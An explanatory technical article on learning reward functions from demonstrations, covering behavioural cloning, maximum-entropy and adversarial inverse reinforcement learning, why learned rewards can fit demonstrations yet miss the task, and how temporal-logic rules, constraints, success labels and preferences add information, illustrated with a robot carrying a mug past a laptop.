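# Learning rewards from demonstrations combined with task rules, success labels and preferences

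## What is learned from demonstrations, and what can be added to them?

In learning from demonstrations, a machine learning system acquires a skill from recordings of someone performing a task. Engineers use it when showing the task is easier than writing down a measure of success. Driving is a standard case because most adults can do it but nobody has a formula for doing it well. Researchers have used demonstrations to train self-driving cars, model helicopters, robot arms and game-playing programs.

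A learner can use recorded demonstrations either to copy the demonstrator's actions or to infer the goal behind them and then train an agent to pursue it. Inferring the goal is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and the goal is expressed as a numerical score called a reward function. Demonstrations alone usually don't fully determine the goal, so researchers often add a little more information, such as a rule, a yes-or-no label, a comparison or a sentence of instruction.

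### The basic terms

The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a score. For a robot that carries a full cup from a kitchen counter to a table, the state is the situation at one moment, meaning where the arm, the cup and the obstacles are. An action is what the robot does next, such as moving its gripper two centimetres to the left. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by assigning probabilities to the possible actions. Running the policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of someone performing the task.

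A reward function gives a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. The return is the total reward along a trajectory. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from behaviour, which is useful because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Gleave and Toyer note that even putting a peg into a hole requires a non-trivial reward function when camera images are the only input.

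### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as a labelled dataset, in which each state is an input and the demonstrator's action is its label. The learner fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. The method uses no reward, and the robot does not have to practise. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes it as the dominant way to imitate from a fixed set of demonstrations.

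The best-known weakness of behavioral cloning is compounding error. A small mistake takes the robot into a state slightly unlike those in the recordings. The policy's predictions are worse there, so the next mistake tends to be larger. The standard analysis bounds the loss of return by the range of possible returns times the number of steps times the error rate per step. If every step can earn up to one point, the range grows with the number of steps, so the bound grows with the square of the task's length.

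Foster and colleagues showed that much of this growth is avoidable. They scored predictions by the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action, and they used the same policy at every step. With this approach, if the expert is deterministic and returns are scaled to a fixed range, the upper bound on the loss does not grow with the length of the task. When they lengthened a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the cloned policies did no worse.

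Imitation can do much worse when actions vary continuously, as with the force on a robot's joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some such tasks, a smooth, deterministic copy of a smooth, deterministic expert makes errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. On a simulated system built to be hard in this way, sending no control signal ended up better than every learned policy. Committing to several actions at a time and sampling actions from a diffusion model (a generative model that turns noise into an output), both common practices in robotics, reduced the errors. The walking task of Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions but showed no exponential growth in errors, so the result is best read as a worst case.

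### Inferring the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that IRL avoids compounding error because a reward ranks whole trajectories, whereas cloning fits one decision at a time. An agent that has drifted from the demonstrations can look for actions that lead back to a high return, but only if it can practise in the real environment or a simulator. When the learner has only the recorded demonstrations, the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues applies to IRL too.

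IRL has a difficulty of its own, which is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal. Every method therefore needs a principle for choosing among rewards, and the most popular one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It begins with an assumption about how demonstrators behave:

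P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a trajectory, R(τ) is its return, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely. One extra point of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, and three extra points make it about 20 times as likely. The formula describes a person who mostly does well and makes large mistakes much less often than small ones. The distribution is called "maximum entropy" because it is the most spread out of the many distributions that reproduce the averages seen in the demonstrations, so it adds no preference beyond what is needed to match those averages.

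The learner next fits the reward by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to make the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible. Raising every reward doesn't help, because Z rises too, so the demonstrations have to gain reward relative to the alternatives. In the original version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state such as the type of road. The learner adjusts the weights in the direction given by the average feature counts in the demonstrations minus the average counts under the current policy. If taxi drivers cover six miles of motorway on an average trip and the current policy covers four, the weight on motorway miles goes up.

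New weights make different trajectories likely, so the learner must recompute the policy before it can take another step. Gleave and Toyer give the procedure, which works backwards from the end of the task:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions a

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking action a in state s, V is the value of being in the state, and π is the policy. Ordinary planning would set V to the value of the best action. The logarithm of a sum used here is a softer maximum, in which the best action counts most and the others keep some probability. The learner then compares feature counts again, adjusts the weights, recomputes the policy, and stops when the counts match. A neural network can replace the weighted sum without changing the loop. Gleave and Toyer say this works well in practice, although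 the original entropy argument no longer applies.

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles, on a map of over 300,000 road segments. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The gain is modest. The learned weights could also be read as time penalties, in seconds, for each kind of turn and road.

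The formula works poorly when outcomes depend on chance. Gleave and Toyer give the example of an agent that can take a long, safe path to a reward of 1, or a shortcut that has equal chances of giving the same reward or a loss of 100. The simple formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose at a small fixed penalty, so if the penalty for delay is large enough, it predicts that the agent will take the shortcut. *Causal* entropy fixes this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, each made knowing the past but not the future. The backward procedure above already works this way. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to models of very large populations of agents.

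Adversarial imitation was developed because recomputing the policy after each adjustment takes a lot of computation. Ho and Ermon proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning amounts to matching the expert's distribution of state-action pairs, and their method, GAIL, uses a classifier to pursue that match directly. The classifier is trained on pairs from the expert, labelled 1, and pairs from the agent, labelled 0 (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). Its output D is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert, and the agent's reward is computed from D. One version of this reward, given in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), is −ln(1 − D), so a pair with D = 0.9 gets a reward of 2.3 and a pair with D = 0.1 gets 0.1. The agent acts, the classifier updates, the policy updates, and the cycle repeats until the classifier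 can no longer tell the two sources apart. D is then 0.5 everywhere and holds no information about the goal. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) changes the classifier so that a usable reward remains after training. In its method, AIRL, D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), where π is the probability the current policy gives to the action. Because the formula accounts for the policy separately through π, the learned function f can serve as the reward.

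### Why the reward is worth having

Ho and Ermon ask why one should learn a reward if the aim is to act like the expert. There is little reason to when conditions are the same as in the demonstrations. Fu and colleagues compared GAIL, which imitates the expert directly, with AIRL, which also learns a reward. Given 50 demonstrations on standard simulated control tasks, the two performed about equally well. GAIL scored higher on a four-legged "ant" (1,359 against 1,239), and AIRL scored higher on a running "half-cheetah" (1,840 against 1,643).

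The difference between copying a policy and learning a reward appears when the environment or the agent's body changes. In one AIRL test, an agent learned to reach a goal in a small maze, and the experimenters then moved the wall to block the old route. In another, they disabled and shrank two of a simulated ant's legs. A policy copied with GAIL did not move the damaged ant forward and scored −58.8. A new policy trained on AIRL's learned reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled on the hind legs, scoring 130.3. Training on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward transferred only partly. In the altered maze, only a reward that depended on the state alone worked reliably, because rewards that also depended on the action favoured the old, blocked route.

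Learning the reward may also let an agent do better than the demonstrator. Cloning imitates the person's actions, including slips. Maximum-entropy IRL treats slips as random departures from a goal, so an agent that maximises the fitted reward outright could in principle avoid them. This argument rests on the model's assumptions, so it is weaker support than an experiment. It also fails for habits. If every demonstrator swings the cup wide around a chair that is no longer there, the swing looks like part of the goal and the fitted reward will favour it.

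### What a person can add

Side information is anything told to the learner about the task beyond the demonstrations. The focus here is on sparse specifications, which state a few facts about the task and leave the rest open. These facts are useful because a reward can fit the data without fitting the task. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) draws this distinction. Five signals recur in the literature, each illustrated here with the robot and the cup.

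| Signal | What the person supplies | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rule | A formula: "grasp the cup, and only after that go to the table" | A whole trajectory |
| Constraint | A limit: "never tilt the cup by more than 20 degrees" | Usually single states or actions |
| Success label | A yes or no: "the cup arrived full" | A final state or a whole trajectory |
| Preference | A choice: "the second run was steadier than the first" | A pair of trajectories |
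| Instruction | A sentence: "bring me the cup, and keep it away from the laptop" | Usually the whole task |

Logical rules are the most exact of these and require the most work from their author. They are usually written in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about order and time. The author has to write the formula, and the robot needs a reliable way to detect each event in it. A rule can express order, which a reward on single states cannot do unless the state also records what has already happened. For example, being at the table may be good only if the robot has already picked up the cup.

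A constraint could be written as a logical rule ("at all times, the tilt is below 20 degrees"), but it works differently in training from a penalty in the reward. A large enough gain elsewhere, such as a faster delivery, can outweigh a penalty, while a strict constraint must hold however large the gain.

To give a success label, a person only has to recognise a good result, which is often easier than producing one. Each label carries little information, because a "no" on a run of several hundred steps does not show which step went wrong. Engineers can train a success classifier on a set of labels and use its output as the reward, so that the person does not have to judge every new attempt.

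To give a preference, a person only has to say which of two recordings is better, without using a rating scale or being able to demonstrate the task. The learner then fits a reward that gives the preferred recording the higher return. The recordings can be short fragments, as in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025). Gleave and Toyer point out that a learner can choose its comparisons to settle what the demonstrations left ambiguous, including behaviour in states that no demonstrator visited. They add that this puts a higher mental load on the person.

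An instruction takes the least effort to give, but it leaves most of the work to the system that turns it into a reward. Ordinary sentences also leave out many details. For example, "away from the laptop" doesn't specify a distance.

These signals overlap. For example, a failed demonstration is in effect a trajectory with the success label "no". Brown and colleagues also count failed demonstrations, rankings, numerical scores and corrections among the types of feedback that researchers have tried.

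## Why can a reward fit every demonstration and still miss the task?

A robot can learn a reward that fits its demonstrations perfectly, maximise that reward competently, and still not do what the person wanted. This failure, called off-task drift, has three main causes. Several rewards may fit the same demonstrations, and the learner may pick the wrong one. The learner may have a wrong model of how the demonstrator's actions relate to their goal. The fitted reward may also be wrong in states that no demonstration covered, and training then steers the policy towards states where the reward is mistakenly high.

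More recordings can reduce errors in unfamiliar states if they include those states. They reduce ambiguity much less when they all come from the same situation, and they can make a learner with a wrong model more confident in its mistake.

### Two rewards for one route

Suppose a robot has to learn how to carry a mug across a room. Three features describe each route: its length, how far it exposes a laptop to spills, and how close it passes to a person. The return of a route is

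return = −length − b × (laptop exposure) + c × (closeness to the person)

The learner's reward function already favors shorter routes. The learner has to infer b, the penalty for endangering the laptop, and c, the value of passing near the person. Length has a fixed weight of 1, because multiplying a whole reward function by a positive number never changes which route is best.

| Room | Route | Length | Laptop | Person | Return under X (b = 3, c = 0) | Return under Y (b = 0, c = 3) |
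|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 4 | 2 | 0 | −10 | −4 |
| First | B | 6 | 0 | 1 | −6 | −3 |
| First | C | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| New | D | 4 | 2 | 2 | −10 | 2 |
| New | E | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

In the first room, the demonstrator takes route B. If B is the best route, its return is at least as high as those of A and C. The comparison with A gives −6 + c ≥ −4 − 2b, which simplifies to 2b + c ≥ 2. The comparison with C gives −6 + c ≥ −8, or c ≥ −2. Any values of b and c that meet both conditions fit the demonstration. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term feasible set for all the rewards that are equally plausible given the information available to the learner.

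Rewards X and Y both lie in this set. Under X, the person took the longer route to protect the laptop. Under Y, the person didn't care about the laptop and wanted to pass near someone, perhaps to offer them a drink. This difference first affects the robot's choice in the new room, where route E scores higher under X and route D, which passes the laptop, scores higher under Y. In general, E scores higher than D only when b is greater than c + 1, and the feasible set includes both rewards that meet this condition and rewards that don't. Even a hundred more recordings of route B would not distinguish X from Y, but one recording of someone choosing E in the new room would rule out Y.

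According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one, without estimating the loss if that choice is wrong. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) instead uses the centroid of the set, a kind of average. That choice is less arbitrary, but it still cannot show whether the person cared about the laptop.

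### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

Some of the ambiguity has nothing to do with which routes happen to be in the room. Potential shaping changes a reward function without changing which policies are better than which:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches by taking action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and the potential Φ is any function that gives a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends. Suppose the doorway has a potential of 10 and every other state has zero. Stepping into the doorway adds 10γ to the reward, and stepping out subtracts 10. The step out comes one step later, so it is discounted by a further factor of γ and the two amounts cancel. Over a whole trajectory, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every route from that start. A learned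 reward could therefore include a large bonus for the doorway even though the person had no interest in doorways.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove how much a learner could find out with unlimited data. They assume that the learner has the right model of the person and that the environment stays the same.

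| Unlimited data of this kind | What the learner still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Runs by an optimal demonstrator | How much worse the other actions are, and most of the reward in states the demonstrator never visits |
| Runs by a noisily rational demonstrator | Potential shaping, the split of reward among chance outcomes, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps |
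| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The scale of the reward, rewards for impossible steps and, in some tasks, everything beyond the order and sign of the rewards |

A person who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. An optimal demonstrator never takes the worse action, so the learner cannot tell whether its reward is lower by one point or a thousand. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes a noisily rational demonstrator, who sometimes does take the worse action, and the learner can infer how much worse it is from how often they take it.

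A reward can also fit every comparison and still miss the task. Suppose a one-step task has three outcomes. Error-free rankings of these outcomes fit rewards of 1, 2 and 10 as well as rewards of 1, 2 and 2.1. If the agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an equal chance of the best and the worst, it should gamble under the first reward, where the gamble's expected reward is 5.5 against a certain 2, but not under the second, where it is 1.55.

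Fragments are more informative than whole runs because a fragment can end in the doorway, where the agent has received the shaping bonus but not yet lost it. This result for fragments is an upper bound, and real data will fall well short of it. As Skalse and colleagues point out, the result depends on the exact form of the noise and on people judging every pair many times.

They also prove that combining two sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either alone, unless one already contains all the information in the other. However, most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities within a single environment. They expect data from several environments to help more.

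The leftover ambiguity is often harmless while the environment stays fixed, since shaping does not change which policy is best, but moving the robot to a new room is riskier. Suppose an action in the old room led to two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 10 for those outcomes would explain the demonstrator's behaviour just as well as rewards of 5 and 5, because only the average matters. If the first outcome is certain in the new room, the action is worth 0 under one reward and 5 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's effects have changed, then for any value we choose, some equally well-fitting reward gives the action that value. Their proof requires rewards that depend on the next state.

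Simpler rewards reduce the problem but do not remove it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that when the reward depends on the state and the action, potential shaping remains undetermined however rich the data are. The shaping term then contains an average over next states, so it carries the old environment's dynamics into the new one. A reward that depends on the state alone can be determined up to a constant if the environment meets a certain condition. This fits the maze experiment of Fu and colleagues, where only a reward of this kind transferred reliably. Another solution is to collect demonstrations in environments with different dynamics. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that this guarantees transfer if the dynamics differ enough, even when the reward is not fully determined.

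### When the learner misreads the demonstrator

The true reward has been in the feasible set so far, but it can also fall outside it. Suppose the person with the mug cares only about length, so b and c are both zero, but never noticed route A. They take B because it is shorter than C, the only other route they know. A learner that assumes they considered all three routes concludes that 2b + c ≥ 2, which excludes the true reward. Choosing more carefully within the feasible set cannot help, because every reward in it gives some weight to the laptop or the person.

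A behavioural model is the learner's assumption about how a reward turns into a policy, and three are standard. Under the optimality model, the demonstrator always takes a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, better actions are exponentially more likely, and the demonstrator values each action as if all later choices will be optimal. Under the causal-entropy model, which underlies the backward procedure of maximum-entropy IRL, the value of an action allows for randomness in later choices too.

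*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far a real demonstrator may depart from each model before the learner goes wrong. The optimality model tolerates no departure. The Boltzmann model leads to the right optimal policies for any demonstrator who takes the best actions most often and gives every action some chance. If the learner must also rank all the other policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong guess about how noisy the demonstrator is. The causal-entropy model falls between the optimality and Boltzmann models. Random slips are therefore fairly safe, but a consistent habit of taking a worse action is not.

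None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong environment dynamics. The discount factor is a particular concern because engineers often set it somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose a person chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 two steps later. If they discount by half at each step, the later reward is worth 0.75 to them, so they take the 1. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that 0.81 times the later reward is at most 1. It therefore puts the later reward at no more than 1.23, when it is actually 3.

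These theorems require the inferred reward to have exactly the right optimal policies or exactly the right ranking, so they don't show whether a small modelling error causes only a small mistake. In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Their measure ignores differences that don't affect behaviour, such as shaping and scale, and is zero only when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They found that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the reward, but this result doesn't show how often such errors occur.

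*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion. If the expert behaves as though pursuing a reward close to the true one, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour, apart from the usual error from limited data. The two results are compatible because the milder one assumes that a single reward close to the true one explains the expert in every environment. This assumption covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal or noisier than the learner expects, but it would not cover someone who overlooks a route in one room and sees every route in the next.

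One response is to model people better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to do this, including models of people who take account of risk or who discount the near future more steeply than the far future. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data but met serious practical difficulties. A wrong model is also hard to notice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that fitting under a wrong model still yields a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own.

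Another response is to drop the behavioural model. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. They keep every reward that respects all the limits. If the person with the mug may be up to two points worse than optimal, the condition from route A becomes 2b + c ≥ 0, and the true reward, with b and c both zero, is feasible again. However, the feasible set is larger, and somebody must supply the limit. A limit that is too tight excludes the true reward, just as a wrong model does. The advantage is that Kim and colleagues constructed datasets on which the error of their feasible set becomes arbitrarily small, while a maximum-entropy method and a ranking method each keep an error above a fixed size.

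### Can behaviour alone reveal both goals and mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot work out a person's biases and goals together just by watching. If it could, a wrong model would matter less. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward and a planner that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair is compatible with the person if the planner, given the reward, produces the observed behaviour. To make the learner's position as strong as possible, they assume it already knows what the person would do in every state.

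Every reward is compatible with some planner. Reversing the sign of reward X in the mug example gives routes A, B and C returns of 10, 6 and 8. A planner that always picks the worst route then takes B, as the demonstrator did. A robot that accepted this explanation would conclude that the person wanted the mug to go past the laptop. If the robot assumes nothing about the planner, then for any policy it follows, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

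Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair of reward and planner. Any compatible pair can generate the person's policy with little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy. In one, the person wants nothing and just acts as they do. In another, the person wants only to perform whatever action they are performing at each moment. Armstrong said in a talk about the result that the simplest explanations tend to make humans fully rational. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner in any sensible pair also adds only a few symbols.

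The weaker half of the argument is the claim that a sensible pair must be more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that a sensible pair has to include details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. One reply is that human behaviour is very complex, so a complex pair could still be the shortest way to generate it. If people's brains contain something like goals and planning, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain them too. A second part of the reply is that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning would also undermine physics, since one could "explain" the history of the universe with laws that only list every event. A possible answer is that a physicist with an odd split between laws and starting conditions can still predict what happens, whereas a robot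 with an odd split between goals and biases will pursue the wrong goal. Even if the reply succeeds, it does not deal with the reversed signs, because simplicity can favour the true reward over its opposite by a few symbols at most.

Another objection is that what people say is also evidence. Someone who says "I should be exercising" while watching television gives the learner reason to think that watching television is a mistake. This helps only if the learner assumes that people usually mean what they say, and recorded actions cannot establish that. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and think that a few simple ones might be enough. Using a rule or a success label for a robot also rests on a normative assumption, that its author meant it as a statement about the goal. For many robot tasks, it is also reasonable to assume that the demonstrator is competent, which rules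 out the absurd pairs. The problem is hardest when people make systematic mistakes and the learner can observe only their behaviour.

### Errors beyond the demonstrations

The reward in the mug example has two unknown numbers. A neural network that computes reward from camera images may have millions, and demonstrations constrain its output only on images like those in the recordings. If no demonstrator ever crossed a wet floor, the network might give wet floors a high reward by accident. No test on the demonstrations would reveal this error, but it would show up in training, because a policy optimized for high returns is likely to find the wet floor and stay there.

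Adversarial methods such as GAIL and AIRL correct some of these errors during training. When the policy drifts onto the wet floor, the classifier learns that experts don't go there, and the reward falls. But this corrects only the errors that the policy being trained runs into. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used finished rewards to train new, randomly initialized policies. They demonstrated failures both in tasks with few states and in continuous control. A good score for the policy trained alongside a reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward describes the task.

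The learner can also penalize anything unfamiliar. *SR-Reward* (2025) learns from a fixed set of recordings, and its reward function tends to overestimate the value of states and actions outside the demonstrations. To counter this, it adds artificial examples during training and lowers their reward according to their distance from the demonstrations. This discourages the wet floor, but would also discourage a good route that nobody happened to record. Success classifiers trained on a limited set of labels have a similar weakness. The evidence on this cause is more limited than the theory of ambiguity and misspecification, and it comes mostly from particular algorithms.

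### Fitting the data and fitting the task

All three causes can produce a reward that fits the demonstrations but misses the task. To make this difference precise, Zhou and Li define a task separately from any reward, as a set of possible policies, a partial order that ranks them, and a non-empty group of acceptable policies. Every acceptable policy ranks at least as high as every unacceptable one. The order is partial because some pairs may be unranked.

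A reward is task-aligned if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return than every unacceptable one. It need not agree with the person about which acceptable policy is best. To fit the data, a reward must instead give the demonstrations a high score compared with what other policies could achieve.

Suppose the task is to deliver the mug without exposing the laptop. Routes B and C are acceptable, and A is not. Reward X is task-aligned because it scores both B (−6) and C (−8) above A (−10). Reward Y fits the demonstration equally well, but it gives B −3, A −4 and C −8. It is therefore misaligned even in the first room, since it scores A above C. This can't be seen from the demonstration, which shows only the winning route, B.

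A reward can also suit the task while fitting the demonstration badly. With b = 3 and c = −3, so that passing close to the person is penalized, the returns are −8 for C, −9 for B and −10 for A. The demonstrator's route no longer has the highest return, so this reward is outside the feasible set. But both acceptable routes still have higher returns than A, and in the new room the robot takes E, which keeps it away from the laptop.

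*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) gives an example in which the best-fitting reward fails the task. An agent must visit each of two states with a probability of at least one half within five steps. To succeed, it has to choose a certain first action between 50% and about 70% of the time. The candidate rewards are weighted mixtures of a point for visiting one state and a point for visiting the other. Given the demonstrations, maximum-entropy IRL puts all the weight on one state. The policy that maximises this reward always chooses the same first action and reaches the other state with a probability below one quarter. The PAGAR algorithm instead trains a policy to do well across a set of rewards that includes mixtures with a worse fit to the demonstrations, and this policy completes the task.

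## What does a logical rule about the task add to demonstrations?

A written rule can cover situations that no demonstration contains. People seldom demonstrate spilling a drink on a laptop, so a learner that sees only careful deliveries has no example of the mistake. The rule "never carry the mug past the laptop" applies to every route, including those no one demonstrated. Demonstrations can still help the robot choose between two routes that both avoid the laptop, since the rule allows either one.

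Researchers have used four ways to combine demonstrations with rules that a person writes before learning starts. A rule can constrain the policy, test each policy that the learner produces, grade the demonstrations, or be a reward program with blanks that the demonstrations fill in. Other methods, such as *ILCL* (2025) and *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026), infer rules from the demonstrations instead.

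### From a sentence to an automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing whole trajectories. Its basic statements, called propositions, are either true or false in each state. For the robot that fetches a cup from the counter, let *cup* mean "the robot is holding the cup" and *table* mean "the robot is at the table". LTL combines propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and four operators for time.

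| Operator | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p is true in the next state |
| F p | eventually | p is true now or at some later time |
| G p | always | p is true now and at every later time |
| p U q | until | q becomes true at some point, and p is true in every state before that |

The rule "go to the table, but only after grasping the cup" becomes

(¬table U cup) ∧ F table

In words, the robot stays away from the table until it holds the cup, and it eventually reaches the table.

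Whether a trajectory satisfies this formula depends on its history, but an ordinary policy depends only on the current state. An automaton records the relevant history using a small number of states of its own, moving between them as propositions become true. Standard algorithms can build one from a formula. The automaton for the cup rule has four states.

| Automaton state | What has happened so far | What changes it |
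|---|---|---|
| Start | Neither event | Grasping the cup leads to Ready, and reaching the table leads to Failed |
| Ready | The robot has held the cup | Reaching the table leads to Done |
| Done | Both events, in the right order | Nothing |
| Failed | The robot reached the table first | Nothing |

The learner then forms the product of the environment and the automaton by pairing each state of one with each state of the other. If the robot can be in 100 places, the product has up to 400 states. Standing next to the table counts as a different state depending on whether the robot has already held the cup, so a reward or policy can treat the two cases differently. The learner can translate old recordings into the product by running the automaton alongside them.

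### Building the rule into the learning objective

*Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information* (Wen, Papusha and Topcu, 2017) tested how much the automaton's memory helps on its own and how much more scoring the learner on the rule adds. A simulated agent on a 10-by-10 grid had to visit two green cells in either order, finish at a yellow cell and never enter a red one. Every demonstration started from the same cell and succeeded, and none visited the upper right corner. The baseline was maximum-likelihood IRL, which, like the maximum-entropy method, looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable.

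The baseline learned negative weights for visiting green cells and for avoiding red ones. One of its features marked the recorded state-action pairs, so it could explain the demonstrations by rewarding those pairs. This gave it little guidance elsewhere. Adding the automaton made success much more likely, but the weight on avoiding red cells stayed small, and the agent still did worst in the upper right.

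In the third version, the learner also computed y(s), the probability that its current policy would satisfy the formula from state s. This probability is 1 once the automaton has reached its success state and 0 where success is no longer possible. Everywhere else, it is the average of y over the possible next states, weighted by how likely the policy is to reach them. The learner then minimised

−log P(demonstrations) − w × (sum of y over all starting states)

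where w sets how much the rule counts. With w at 0.01, the probability of success averaged 0.999 over the starting cells and was never below 0.962. Changing w barely affected the fit to the demonstrations but had a large effect on the average probability of success. Many rewards therefore fit the recordings about equally well, and the rule picked out the ones that accomplished the task. This was a single small grid, however, and the researchers had built some of the features from the automaton.

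A weighted term still allows a better fit to outweigh a broken rule. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, set a minimum probability instead. They look for a reward and a policy that match the expert's return and have the highest possible causal entropy, subject to

Pr(φ) ≥ λ

φ is the formula, and λ is a number such as 0.9. The algorithm first finds the states of the product where the formula is certain to be satisfied. Pr(φ) is then the probability of reaching one of those states. This probability is a linear function of how often the policy visits each state. The algorithm then runs the same loop as maximum-entropy IRL, except that each new policy must satisfy the constraint.

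The agents see only part of their surroundings, and the expert may see more. In a 14-cell maze with traps, the agent could see only the walls next to it, and the rule was to avoid the traps with a probability of at least 0.9. Without the rule, a policy with no memory earned 57% less reward when it learned from an expert who could see everything than when it learned from one with a partial view, and a policy with memory earned 18% less. With the rule, policies did about equally well whichever expert they learned from.

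The rule made a larger difference in a game where the agent had to reach an exit without two moving players detecting it. The rule required that, with a probability above 0.98, the agent stay undetected until it reached the exit. The policy learned with the rule was optimal, while the agent trained without it failed to learn the task and seemed to learn only to avoid detection and collisions.

The third test used a simulated ground vehicle in a village and 10 demonstrations from a person steering it remotely. The person preferred road to grass and grass to gravel, but often drove on gravel anyway. Djeumou and colleagues added the rule ¬gravel U goal, which requires the vehicle to avoid gravel until it reaches the goal, and set it to hold with a probability of at least 0.9. The learner with the rule avoided the gravel and reached a target, while the learner without it drove on the gravel.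 The rule corrected the demonstrations here, which raises the separate question of which to trust when they conflict. The method requires knowing how the environment behaves and how often the sensors are wrong.

### A ban also explains the demonstration

A hard rule also has a less obvious drawback, which the mug example shows. The choice of route B over the shorter route A, which passed the laptop, implied that 2b + c ≥ 2, where b is the penalty for endangering the laptop and c is the value of passing near a person. The comparison with route C added the constraint c ≥ −2.

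Now suppose everyone knows that passing the laptop is banned. The person could not have taken A, however good it was, so the first condition disappears and only c ≥ −2 remains. The demonstration now gives no information about b. Even a person who cares only about length, with b and c both zero, would have taken B.

With the ban, the robot still takes route E in the second room, whatever b and c are, because route D passes the laptop and E does not. The lost information matters when the ban no longer applies or when no route can satisfy it. Suppose a third room, away from any people, has only two routes. One has length 4 and exposes the laptop by 2 units, and the other has length 5 and exposes it by 1 unit. The second is better if b is greater than 1. Without the ban, and with c equal to zero, the first demonstration would have shown that b is at least 1. With the ban, b could be zero, so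 the robot has no reason to choose the safer route.

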